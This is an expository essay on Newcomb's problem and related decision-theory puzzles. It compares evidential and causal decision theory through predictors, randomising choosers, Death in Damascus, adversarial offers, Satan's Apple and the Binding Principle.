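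Aaronson thinks that a predictor would have to run a complete copy of a person to predict a choice she makes by counting letters. He recommends taking one box because the participant can't tell whether she is the copy, which is much the same reason Neal gives. One of his readers objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. That seems right for most people, who don't choose by counting letters. A predictor could be wrong about everyone who does and still be right nine times in ten overall. But someone who uses the letter count can't control whether it leads her to take one box or both, so using it is much like tossing a coin.

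A reader of Aaronson's lecture suggested that the chooser base her decision on a mathematical fact she doesn't yet know but could look up or calculate, such as whether a certain digit in a very large number is even. Another reader replied that she would have to calculate the digit before she could choose, and that the predictor could calculate it too. Using such a fact helps her only if she can do more calculation than the predictor.

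### Taking both boxes on principle

Some people defend taking both boxes because they think nobody can predict free choices. According to the online essay *Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher George Schlesinger argued in 1974 that one should take both because voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices* (1977), he denies that the so-called predictor has great predictive powers and holds that no evidence could ever establish that it has them.

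If Schlesinger is right, the participant doesn't need to outwit anyone and the one-boxer's figures are worthless, but it is hard to see why evidence should count for nothing here. A being that guessed by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching the choices of 100 strangers. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate either, since EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 0.5005.

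Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, would also take both boxes without hesitation. In his letter to *Scientific American*, which Gardner printed, he calls himself a determinist but thinks that anyone worthy of being called human would prefer free will if it could exist. He treats the predictor as God. If God has foreseen his choice and left the box empty, Asimov gives up a million dollars for "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". If God has made a mistake, he gets the million and, more importantly to him, shows that God is not all-knowing. He thinks people who take one box get their million but show that they are willing to be slaves for it.

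Asimov wants something besides money, so we can't judge him irrational on money alone. Suppose the gesture is worth G dollars to him. At R = 0.9, EDT values taking both boxes at $101,000 + G and taking one at $900,000, so it favours taking both if G is above $799,000. He seems to value the gesture at $1 million or more, which is enough for EDT to favour taking both. CDT favours taking both even if G is zero.

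Asimov's gesture doesn't make him any harder to predict. He expects God to have foreseen it and calls it a futile vote for free will, and anyone who had read his letter could predict his choice. Nozick noticed that nobody had written in to recommend taking one box on the ground that it would either win the million or prove the predictor fallible. If Asimov mainly wanted to expose a mistake, he would have no reason to prefer two boxes, because at R = 0.9 either choice exposes one about one time in ten. He seems to care more about refusing the bribe.

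Other readers looked for something the predictor hadn't considered. One would take both boxes but open only the one with $1,000 in it, and another would leave the opaque box behind. A third would offer, before choosing, to sell somebody the contents of whatever he chose, for $10,000. That would be a good price for a two-boxer facing an almost infallible predictor, since he could otherwise expect little more than $1,000. But the buyer would have to think that the seller was going to take one box, or that the predictor had made a mistake. When another reader proposed to cheat by scanning the boxes, Nozick asked what prevents the predictor from taking that into account, and the same question applies to all these schemes.

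### The agent who falsifies every prediction

In the transparent version of the game, a determined participant really can make any prediction false. She looks at the boxes and does the opposite of what their contents show that the predictor expected:

| What she sees | What the predictor expected | What she takes | What she receives | The prediction was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The million is there | One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | wrong |
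| The million is missing | Both boxes | One box | $0 | wrong |

The table covers everything the predictor could do. However much it knows about her, and even if it can see into the future, it can't fill the boxes to match her choice. An infallible predictor therefore can't play this game with her. It could play with someone who does the opposite, taking one box if she sees the million and both if she doesn't, because her choice would make either prediction true.

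The contrary participant must value surprising the predictor at more than $1,000, because that is what she gives up when the million is missing.

In the standard game, the contrary participant still wants to do the opposite of what the predictor expected, but she can't act on this because the opaque box hides the prediction. In his comments on the letters, Nozick mentions a version in which the far side of the opaque box is glass and someone has been looking into it for a week. If that person could signal to her, she would know the prediction, as in the transparent game. Without such help, she would have to work it out herself.

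### Working out the prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that a person who could work out the prediction would be impossible to predict. He begins with everyday cases, such as an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver for collisions because the driver has a terrible record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, so he takes more care and proves the agent wrong.

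Scriven's argument concerns a chooser who picks rationally from at least two options and cares more about falsifying a predictor's prediction than about which option he gets. He also knows what data the predictor has and can calculate what follows from them before he has to choose. If the data imply that he will pick a particular option, he works this out and picks another, so what the data imply is false. Accurate data therefore can't imply any prediction of his choice.

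A critic might say that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, since perhaps nobody could defy a prediction based on complete knowledge. Scriven answers with an experiment. Somebody announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching the psychologist's prediction. After ten rounds, the probability that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied, at least once, the prediction that complete knowledge would have produced.

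He concludes that even God could know what we will do only by hiding that knowledge from us or taking away our ability to be contrary. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box hides the prediction from us.

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in this argument in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), years before Lewis wrote about Newcomb's problem. They point out that the predictor's failure proves nothing if it ran out of time or computing power. So the predictor must have enough of both to forecast the chooser, and the chooser must have enough to copy the predictor's calculation. Scriven takes for granted that the same pair could meet both conditions.

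To see why that is doubtful, suppose that the chooser and the predictor each have to go through every step of the other's calculation and then take one more. If the chooser can do a million steps, the predictor needs a million and one, and the chooser would then need a million and two to copy the predictor. Whichever can do more calculation wins. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction and can't defy it. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

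For any chooser there may be a possible predictor who could forecast his choice, and for any predictor a possible chooser who could evade the forecast. It doesn't follow that two such opponents could both finish their calculations when they face each other. Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser who can calculate without limit and waits to choose until he knows the prediction. But if choosers can be unlimited, so can predictors, and two unlimited opponents could calculate forever.

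Lewis and Richardson argue that the predictor cannot defeat Scriven's contrary chooser by reversing its forecast, as some people first suggest. A chooser who can copy the predictor's calculation also copies that reversal and any further ones, then defies the final forecast. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has the advantage, because it needs to forecast only what the participant finally does, however many times she changes her mind.

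Lewis and Richardson don't prove that Scriven's hidden assumption is false. Part of their case is that it leads to a conclusion they find incredible, which wouldn't persuade Scriven. But even if Scriven is right, his argument doesn't help a participant in Newcomb's problem much, because she doesn't meet his third condition. She has paper and pencil but not the predictor's data. One of Aaronson's readers quotes him as saying that the predictor would be in trouble if you had a copy of its computer, but you don't.

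If she did have one, she would know what was in the opaque box, like the philosophy student whose oracle asks only one question, and she would no longer be in Newcomb's problem. The knowledge wouldn't be worth paying for if she followed CDT, because she would take both boxes whatever the opaque one held.

### Whether such a predictor is possible

Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 17 thought that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that the predictor could not exist, and the other five suggested cheating. George Fredericks, a physicist, argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal that was going to reach the participant's eyes, which would require information to travel faster than light. That may be a good objection to a perfect predictor, but a predictor that is right nine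 times in ten doesn't need to know about every signal.

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, J. L. Mackie judged that the situation, on its intended interpretation, "simply cannot occur". Coelho, who quotes him in a 2025 blog post, argues that nobody can rationally believe she is in this situation. Before choosing, she would have to know that the prediction will probably match her act. Coelho thinks she could know this only if she knew both the prediction and the act, or knew of some law connecting them. But if the law settled her act without her deliberation, she would have no decision to make, and if it left the act open, she couldn't know in advance that the prediction would match.

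But people often know that two things will match without knowing what either one is. A student can have good reason to trust the answers at the back of her textbook before she has looked at them or done the exercises, because the publisher's earlier books were reliable. Similarly, the predictor's record can give the participant reason to expect the prediction to match her choice before she has made it.

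Slezak thinks that the problem has no right answer because it hides a contradiction. He compares it with the Liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is false". If that sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. He writes the participant's situation as two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

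If the demon predicts whatever I choose, and I choose the opposite of what it predicts, then I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which is impossible. Slezak concludes that the participant is really playing against herself, because when she thinks about what the demon will predict, she is thinking about her own choice, including her thoughts about the demon.

The derivation is correct, but it describes the contrary participant from the transparent game, facing a perfect predictor. Most people in front of the boxes have no policy of doing the opposite of what the predictor expects, and couldn't follow one because they don't know what it expects. If a person decides on one box and the predictor foresaw it, Slezak's second statement is true and his first is false. If the predictor is sometimes wrong, the two statements don't even contradict each other. Slezak also proposes building a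 laboratory version that works like the brain-reading predictor Neal ridicules, and nobody could build one if the problem contained a contradiction.

### An agent that defies its own proofs

A computer program can use contrariness to keep its reasoning in order. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes an agent that plays Newcomb's problem by proving theorems. The model is meant to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise. The agent is a program inside a larger program that represents the world, and it can read the code of both. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and it has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists.

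The natural design, in which the agent proves what it can about the result of each act and then picks the best act, can fail because logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false. If the agent can prove that it will take both boxes, it can also prove "if I take one box, I will get nothing", or any other sum. An agent that found such a proof first might take both boxes because of it, which would make the first part false and so the whole sentence true.

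Slepnev's agent follows a rule that rules this out, which he credits to Vladimir Nesov:

1. If the system proves that the agent will not do some act, the agent does that act at once.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a payoff that it can prove will follow from each act.
3. It does the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". He assumes that the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The system then can't prove that the agent won't do an act, because the agent would respond by doing it, which would make the theorem false. So the agent never has to carry out its threat, and the system can't prove in advance what the agent will choose.

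In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the opaque box by running the agent's own program, so the prediction is always right. The proof system can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box pays $42. Taking one box can't pay both amounts, so the system could prove that the agent won't take one box. The agent would respond to that proof by immediately taking one box, which would make the proof's conclusion false, and a sound system can't prove anything false. So the system proves no misleading payoffs, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

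This gives the agent a clear way to compare its options even though its program determines what it will do. It doesn't deceive outside observers. Anyone who trusts the formal system can follow the same argument and predict that the agent will take one box, and in this game the agent gets its million because of that prediction.

The threat would harm the agent if the predictor had to rely on the same formal system. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if the system proves that the agent will take one box. That proof would also show that the agent will not take both, and the agent would then immediately take both. So a sound system contains no such proof, and the opaque box stays empty because the agent has made itself unpredictable to this predictor.

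## Leaving the choice to chance

A participant who can't outguess the predictor could let her choice depend on something it can't foresee. She might toss a coin in the second room and take one box on heads and both on tails. Even a predictor that knew her mind perfectly would not know which she would do. This is a **mixed act**, in which the choice between the options is made by a chance device with set probabilities. The probabilities don't have to be equal, so she could instead roll a die and take both boxes only on a six. Let p be the probability that the device's result is to take one box.

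The player tosses the coin after the predictor has filled the boxes, so how it lands doesn't affect whether the million is there. But the predictor may foresee that she will toss a coin, and even how she will weight it, so the probability m that the million is there can depend on p, the probability that she takes only the opaque box. Her expected winnings are m × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify m for her. The predictor has to forecast either one box or both, and neither forecast is obviously right for someone who will choose by tossing a coin.

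### Three rules for people who toss coins

Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise comes from an endnote to his 1969 paper. It covers people who toss a coin and people who let the colour of the next thing they see decide. Under this rule m is zero, and someone who tosses a fair coin averages $500. She would do better to take both boxes, which always gets her at least $1,000. Even if the predictor overlooked one coin-tosser in ten and gave her the million, coin-tossers would average only $100,500, compared with $101,000 for two-boxers at R = 0.9.

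Aaronson's rule, as Neal reports it, is gentler. If the predictor foresees that you will take one box with probability p, it puts in the million with probability p. Expected winnings are then $1,000 + p × $999,000, which comes to $500,500 for a fair coin and rises steadily to $1,000,000 for someone certain to take one box. A follower of EDT will therefore choose p = 1, and so use no coin. A follower of CDT, who treats the contents of the box as settled, will choose p = 0. Neal observes that the two theories still disagree, although the predictor may now be right only half the time, as it would be if everybody tossed fair coins.

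Under a third rule, the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely and fills the box whenever p is above one half. Neal mentions a similar standard, under which a forecast of one box counts as correct if p is at least one half. A participant can take advantage of this by setting p at 0.51. The million is then certain to be there, and 49% of the time she takes the visible thousand as well, so she averages $1,000,490. Moving p closer to one half brings her average closer to $1,000,500.

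| What the predictor does about people who randomise | Average with a fair coin | Best p by EDT | Best p by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty (Nozick's rule) | $500 | 1 | 0 |
| Fills the box with probability p (Aaronson's rule) | $500,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Fills the box if one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,500 if the predictor treats a tie as one-boxing, otherwise $500 | Just above one half, or exactly one half if ties count | 0 |

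A follower of EDT has a reason to use a coin only if the predictor goes by her likelier act, and even then she gains at most $500 over taking one box. The predictor must also judge the coin's weighting almost perfectly. Someone whose coin slightly favours taking one box is presumably harder to classify than someone who has firmly decided to do so. If using the coin lowers her probability of getting the million by more than 0.0005, she would do better without it.

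### What the coin costs by CDT

The predictor's rule makes no difference to a follower of CDT in the second room, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to her than taking one, whatever m is. A fair coin makes her leave the $1,000 behind half the time, so tossing it costs her $500 on average compared with taking both boxes. A coin that makes her take one box with probability p costs her p × $1,000.

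More generally, CDT never ranks tossing a coin above every definite choice. If the probabilities of the possible situations stay fixed, the expected value of a mixed act is the weighted average of the expected values of the acts it mixes, and an average can't be higher than its highest component. At most, the coin can tie with the best definite choice.

On Monday, before the predictor has examined her, she can still influence m. If she knew that it would predict whichever act was likelier, she could bind herself to a coin with p = 0.51 and expect $490 more than if she had bound herself to one box. But she would have to bind herself to act on the result as well as to toss the coin. Without that commitment, suppose she tosses the coin in the second room and the result is "one box". Taking both would still get her another $1,000, so if she follows CDT she will ignore the coin. A good predictor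 would foresee this and treat her as an ordinary two-boxer.

### Whether the predictor may penalise chance

Neal sees no good reason for Nozick's rule. He compares it to a rule under which the predictor leaves the box empty if the participant uses logarithms while thinking about her choice. Everyone would find that rule odd, and he thinks it is just as odd to rule out randomising, which people commonly do in games.

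Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* attributes the rule to Newcomb and objects that it violates algorithm-independence, the idea that a person's reward should depend on what she chooses and not on how she reaches the choice. It suggests supposing instead that the predictor can foresee how coins land, so that flipping a coin doesn't make the participant harder to predict. The predictor then regards her as a one-boxer if the coin is going to land heads and a two-boxer if it is going to land tails. With a fair coin she averages $500,500, the same as under Aaronson's rule. This is true at any accuracy, because a higher R raises one-boxers' average winnings by as much as it lowers two-boxers'.

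Nozick's rule is still useful, because coin tosses that the predictor can't foresee undermine the assumption that it is equally likely to be right whichever choice the participant makes. In an example from Neal, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell the two groups apart, so it forecasts one box for the first group and both for the second. An outside observer will find that it predicted 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers correctly, as the problem requires.

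But a participant who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor has put her in the first group, so she knows that the million is there. The prediction is then certain to be right if her coin toss selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects both. The figure of 0.8 describes only her overall chance, before the toss, of acting as predicted, and no longer applies to either choice separately. Neal suggests that one could weaken the requirement to cover just this overall chance.

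With the weaker requirement, EDT switches to favouring two-boxing once the participant knows her own p, because learning which way the coin fell then gives her no further information about the box. But if she ignores the coin for this reason, she was never someone who would take one box with probability 0.8, and a good predictor would have put her in a different group.

Neal doesn't think the option of choosing at random matters much for the standard problem. The usual arguments favour either one box or two, and a participant who finds them equally strong can simply pick either. He accepts that discussions of the problem don't apply to the rare person who insists on using chance.

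Randomising can also be hard to detect, because a person can do it in her head. Neal's example of **mental randomisation**, which is similar to Aaronson's letter count, is deciding to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result may not be random to the predictor, who could look up the number, and a predictor that simulates thoughts in detail might foresee the results of subtler methods too. But to apply Nozick's rule to such people, the predictor would also have to detect that they were randomising. Neal imagines that mental randomising might produce a distinctive pattern of brain waves, though he thinks it probably doesn't.

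Other writers on prediction puzzles have made stipulations much like Nozick's. Neal quotes Spencer and Wells, who in 2019 described a hostile predictor called the Frustrator. They assume that the agent can't use a mixed act, perhaps because she can't randomise, or because the Frustrator is very good at detecting people who randomise and punishes them severely.

### Several unreliable simulations

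Neal finds one version of Newcomb's problem in which a random choice may be best. In it, the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts slightly inaccurately, so it runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The real participant and each simulated one choose at random, independently, with the same probability p.

If there were only one simulation, it would take one box with probability p, so the predictor would fill the box with probability p. This is Aaronson's rule, under which the participant does best by not tossing a coin. With three simulations, she loses the million only if at least two of them take both boxes.

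Let e be the small probability that each participant, real or simulated, takes both boxes. The real participant then gains an average of $1,000 × e from the visible thousand. The probability that two or more of the simulations take both boxes is about 3e², which costs her an average of about $3,000,000 × e². When e is very small, e² is much smaller, so a tiny chance of taking both boxes gains more than it loses. The best value of e is about 1 in 6,000, which brings in nearly 17 cents and costs a little over 8, for a net gain of about 8 cents. Neal's exact calculation gives p, the probability of taking only one box, as 0.99983, with average winnings of $1,000,000.08.

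He admits that eight cents is an underwhelming gain, and checks whether a participant would choose this p for herself. She thinks there is a one in four chance that she is the real participant, in which case taking one box loses her $1,000. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, and then taking one box secures the million. At the best value of p, the expected loss and gain from taking one box are equal, so she won't regret the result of her toss, whatever it is. EDT and CDT agree here because she judges how the others are likely to choose from her known p, not from the outcome of her own toss.

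So under CDT, a fair coin costs the participant $500 only if she is sure that she is not one of the predictor's simulations. Neal also argues that the case refutes the idea that a real participant and her simulations are the same person and must choose alike, because they do slightly better by deciding independently.

The gain grows if the predictor runs more simulations. With 1,001 simulations and p = 0.6, a majority is practically certain to take one box, while the real participant takes both 40% of the time and gains $400 on average. As the number of simulations rises, the majority more reliably takes the likelier act, and the possible gain approaches the same limit of $500.

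### Death in Damascus

Tossing a coin helps far more when the predictor wants to harm the person choosing. Gibbard and Harper gave an example in 1978, in a story much like Maugham's tale of the servant who fled to Samarra. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he has an appointment with you tomorrow. He chose the place, either Damascus or Aleppo, long ago by predicting where you would be, and he is very good at predicting what people do. You will survive only if you are in the other city.

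*Death in Damascus* explains why you can't settle on either city. If you decide to stay in Damascus, you have reason to think Death will be there and that you would be safe in Aleppo. If you then decide to go to Aleppo, you have reason to think he will be there instead. Some decision theories have you switch back and forth forever.

If Death is right 99% of the time, you have a one-in-a-hundred chance of surviving, whichever city you choose. If you toss a coin to decide, and he can't predict how it will land, you have an even chance. The coin improves your chances whenever he would otherwise be right more than half the time.

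Death's mistakes always save you, but in Newcomb's problem a wrong prediction can help or hurt. The two outcomes in which the predictor is wrong pay $1,001,000 and nothing, and the two in which it is right pay $1,000,000 and $1,000. Both pairs average $500,500, so making the prediction less reliable has no value in itself. Unpredictability helps against a predictor who punishes people for being predictable, but seldom against one who rewards a predicted act. Where it does help against the second kind, as with a predictor that fills the box for anyone more likely to take one box than two, the gain is at most $500.

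### Paying for the coin

Arif Ahmed's paper "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant to the story, who for a small fee will toss a coin and tell you the result. Death can predict whether you will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's figures, which value survival at 10 and death at 0. If we average over heads and tails, they are:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
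|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 5 − fee | 5 − fee |

According to EDT, you should pay for the toss. If Death is right 99% of the time, choosing either city yourself is worth 0.1, so the toss is worth buying for any fee below 4.9, which is nearly half the value of your life.

By CDT, you should refuse the toss, however small the fee. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10x and going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 10x. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth slightly less than 5. For example, if you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, you may as well pick one yourself and keep the fee. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

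The averaging argument by which tossing a coin costs $500 in Newcomb's problem applies here too, but refusing the coin is harder to defend. A two-boxer can say that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, so she never needs to know m. Lu points out that this reasoning fails in Ahmed's case, where no act is best wherever Death is. The chooser has to form an opinion about x, and that opinion changes as she makes up her mind.

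Lu nevertheless defends CDT. In Ahmed's story, Death can foresee almost any human decision but not a coin toss, and Lu thinks the story is incomplete without some explanation of how this is possible. After considering several explanations, Lu finds it much less clear that paying for the coin is rational, and suggests that followers of CDT can accept the theory's advice even though it seems wrong at first.

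The problem doesn't require Death to have a fantastic power. Suppose he knows a lot about how travellers behave and is right three times in four. The merchant's device could be a Geiger counter, whose clicks don't depend on anybody's habits. By EDT, either city is then worth 2.5, and the toss is worth nearly twice that if the fee is small. CDT still recommends not paying the fee.

### Reasoning one's way into chance

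Schwarz replies to Ahmed in a blog post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. He thinks Ahmed's argument overlooks how a follower of CDT would deliberate. As she starts to favour Damascus, she becomes more confident that Death is there, and Aleppo looks better. She can't rationally settle on Aleppo either, for the same reason. It seems that she must end up exactly undecided between them, having "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device", as William Harper put it, and that something other than her reasoning will have to break the tie.

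If Death can't foresee how the tie will break, she gets the benefit of a coin without paying for one. Schwarz compares the average results according to what Death can foresee:

| Death can foresee | A follower of CDT averages | A follower of EDT averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how her indecision will end | 5 | 5 − fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How her indecision will end, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − fee |
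| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection needs the third row. CDT does better in the first two, so Schwarz thinks that those versions count against EDT instead.

Schwarz then argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in the third row. If Death knows how the tie will break, staying undecided is certain to be fatal, and any definite choice looks better. But no definite choice is stable. If you settle on one city, the other looks safer. If you settle on the coin, Death's choice of city no longer depends on where you will end up, so you might as well go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. He concedes that it is awkward for CDT to endorse no option. He suggests that the theory may have no advice to give here, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. Tossing the coin would be the best of these if each were judged by what you could expect after deciding on it.

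To make the instability seem less strange, he replaces the fee for using the coin with a worse penalty, the loss of your arms. If you were confident that you would use the coin, you would surely notice that walking to Aleppo gave you the same chance of survival and let you keep your arms. That is true as long as Death expected you to use the coin. But if you are someone who would change your mind at this point, Death has probably foreseen it and gone to Aleppo. Avoiding the penalty this way is tempting for the same reason as planning to take one box and switching at the last second, and it works just as rarely.

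Neal describes a game, Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", in which people might also reason their way into choosing at random. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the participant to take it alone. After choosing, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was wrong wins her $75 if she is correct and loses her $25 if she isn't.

Suppose she plans to bet that the prediction was wrong. If she takes one box, she ends up with $75 whatever the predictor expected. If she takes both, she gets $175 if the predictor expected one box and loses $25 if it expected both. According to CDT, she should take both boxes if she thinks the predictor probably expected one. But as she leans towards taking both, she comes to think the predictor probably expected both, and taking one box looks better again.

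To show how this might end, Neal imagines that the chooser registers her choice on a display and can change it by pressing a button until a hidden timer runs out. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice depends on exactly when the timer stops. Her reasoning balances when she thinks she is equally likely to end up with one box or two, which makes her choice as unpredictable as a coin toss, though she didn't intend it to be. Neal argues that this game, unlike the standard problem, would require fantastic technology to run.

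### A seller who predicts her customers

Being predictable can also cost a follower of CDT money in an ordinary sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an "Adversarial Offer" in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expects him not to buy. Suppose her predictions are right three times in four.

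The box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller failed to predict his choice, which happens a quarter of the time. His expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents, so according to EDT he should not buy a box.

According to CDT, he should buy a box. The seller can't have expected him to buy both boxes, so she has filled at least one. The probabilities that the two boxes contain money therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that she expected him to buy the first box and a 40% chance that she expected the second, then the second box has a 60% chance of containing $3. Buying it has an expected gain of 80 cents, so he buys it. But if the seller can usually follow this reasoning, he will lose an average of 25 cents each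 time he accepts such an offer.

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses a second version, in which the buyer can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer. If he follows CDT and knows that he will buy a box when he sees the offer, he expects to lose 25 cents by going ahead, so he pays the 20 cents. Yet he could have kept his money by not paying and then buying nothing. He is certain to end up 20 cents worse off than he needed to be, even if the seller can't predict anything correctly.

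If the buyer chose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would pick one with $3 in it at least half the time and gain an average of at least 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument therefore assumes that he has no such device. But he might not use one if he had it, because CDT ranks tossing a coin no higher than buying the better of the two boxes. In the example, he values the coin toss at 50 cents and the second box at 80, so he would buy the second box.

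The seller could also protect herself with a version of Nozick's rule, by leaving both boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss a coin. If she foresaw the toss, the buyer would lose his whole dollar, so he would do better to buy nothing.

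## Whether a missing ability excuses a decision rule

The buyer who loses money to this seller might say that his decision rule is not at fault. If he could have bound himself beforehand to buy nothing, CDT would have recommended doing so, and he would have kept his money. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend CDT this way in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They think a perfectly rational person can come to ruin just because she can't bind herself.

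### Satan's Apple

In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can eat any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She likes apple, but she cares more about staying in the Garden.

Meacham makes the first piece half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Eve values each piece at its fraction of the apple, and leaving the Garden at -10. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered them all within two minutes.

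Suppose Eve can't bind herself, and believes that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. When Satan offers the first piece, there are two possibilities:

- She is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces. Then she will lose the Garden whatever she does now, and this piece adds 0.5.
- She is going to take only finitely many of the others. Then she will keep the Garden whatever she does now, and this piece adds 0.5.

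So she takes it, and every other piece for the same reason. She eats a whole apple, worth 1, and loses 10, which leaves her at −9. Refusing everything would have left her at 0, and stopping after ten pieces would have left her at about 0.999. She can work this out in advance and still have no reason to refuse any particular piece. A vow to stop after the first million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece will be worth taking too.

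Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rational to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so if he turns down his piece, Eve only loses a bite of apple. A follower of EDT might disagree, since an adviser who thinks the others reason as he does can take his own refusal as evidence that they will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't count such evidence as a reason to refuse.

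Binding would save Eve because it would turn her endless series of choices into a single one. She could commit herself at the start to a complete list of pieces, such as the first million and no others. Many lists are very good, but none is the best, since she could always add one more piece. So she doesn't have to include a piece merely because including it would improve any list. That kind of reasoning works when the options are finite. For example, if your green trousers go better than any other pair with everything else you might wear, your best outfit includes them. Eve's case doesn't weaken the dominance argument for taking both boxes, because a participant in Newcomb's problem has only two options.

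### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this defence into what he calls the **Binding Principle**: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues don't state the principle in their paper, but they told him he had understood their position correctly. "Binding" here means having extra acts that lead straight to the outcome of a plan, not having a strong will.

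The principle needs a restriction. Suppose a rule requires the best act from people who can bind themselves and the worst act from people who can't. Only people who can't bind themselves get terrible advice, but that doesn't excuse the rule. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to rules whose advice depends solely on how likely the agent now thinks each possibility is, how much she values it, and which acts are open to her. CDT and EDT are both rules of this kind.

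### What the principle does to Newcomb's problem

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers can answer that followers of EDT also end up poor in some games. If being poor doesn't show that EDT is wrong in those games, it shouldn't show that CDT is wrong in Newcomb's problem.

The transparent version is such a game. Frank Arntzenius devised another in 2008, which Meacham retells. The Yankees and the Red Sox are going to play ten games of baseball, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. You have to bet on every game, at these stakes:

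| | The Yankees win | The Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

Suppose you follow EDT. If you hear that you will win your bet, you bet on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If you hear that you will lose, you also bet on the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. You therefore bet on the Red Sox in all ten games. You can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7.

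Meacham reasons that a follower of CDT will ignore the predictor, because its messages have no effect on who wins the baseball game, and so will back the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. This reasoning has a small gap, since someone who knows that she always backs the Yankees can infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox are about to win, and CDT would then favour switching. But if she would switch for that reason, an infallible predictor would have no true message to give her when the Red Sox were going to win. Arntzenius's game admits only people whose habits let the predictor be right, and Meacham stipulates that followers of both theories qualify.

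Under the Binding Principle, two-boxers can't use either game as an argument against EDT. In the transparent version, a follower of EDT who can bind herself commits to one box before she looks, and probably gets the million. In the baseball game, she commits to the Yankees before the predictor speaks, and does as well as anyone. Only followers of EDT who can't bind themselves end up poor, and by the principle that doesn't count against the theory.

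The same principle doesn't excuse CDT when the prediction came before the participant's birth. Binding is then always too late, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes and expects to be poorer than the one-boxers whether or not she can bind herself. Her loss therefore doesn't depend on a missing ability. Causal decision theorists offered this defence to protect standard decision theory, but it excuses EDT's losses and not CDT's most famous one. It also undercuts the argument from the baseball game, which one of the three devised a few years later to support CDT.

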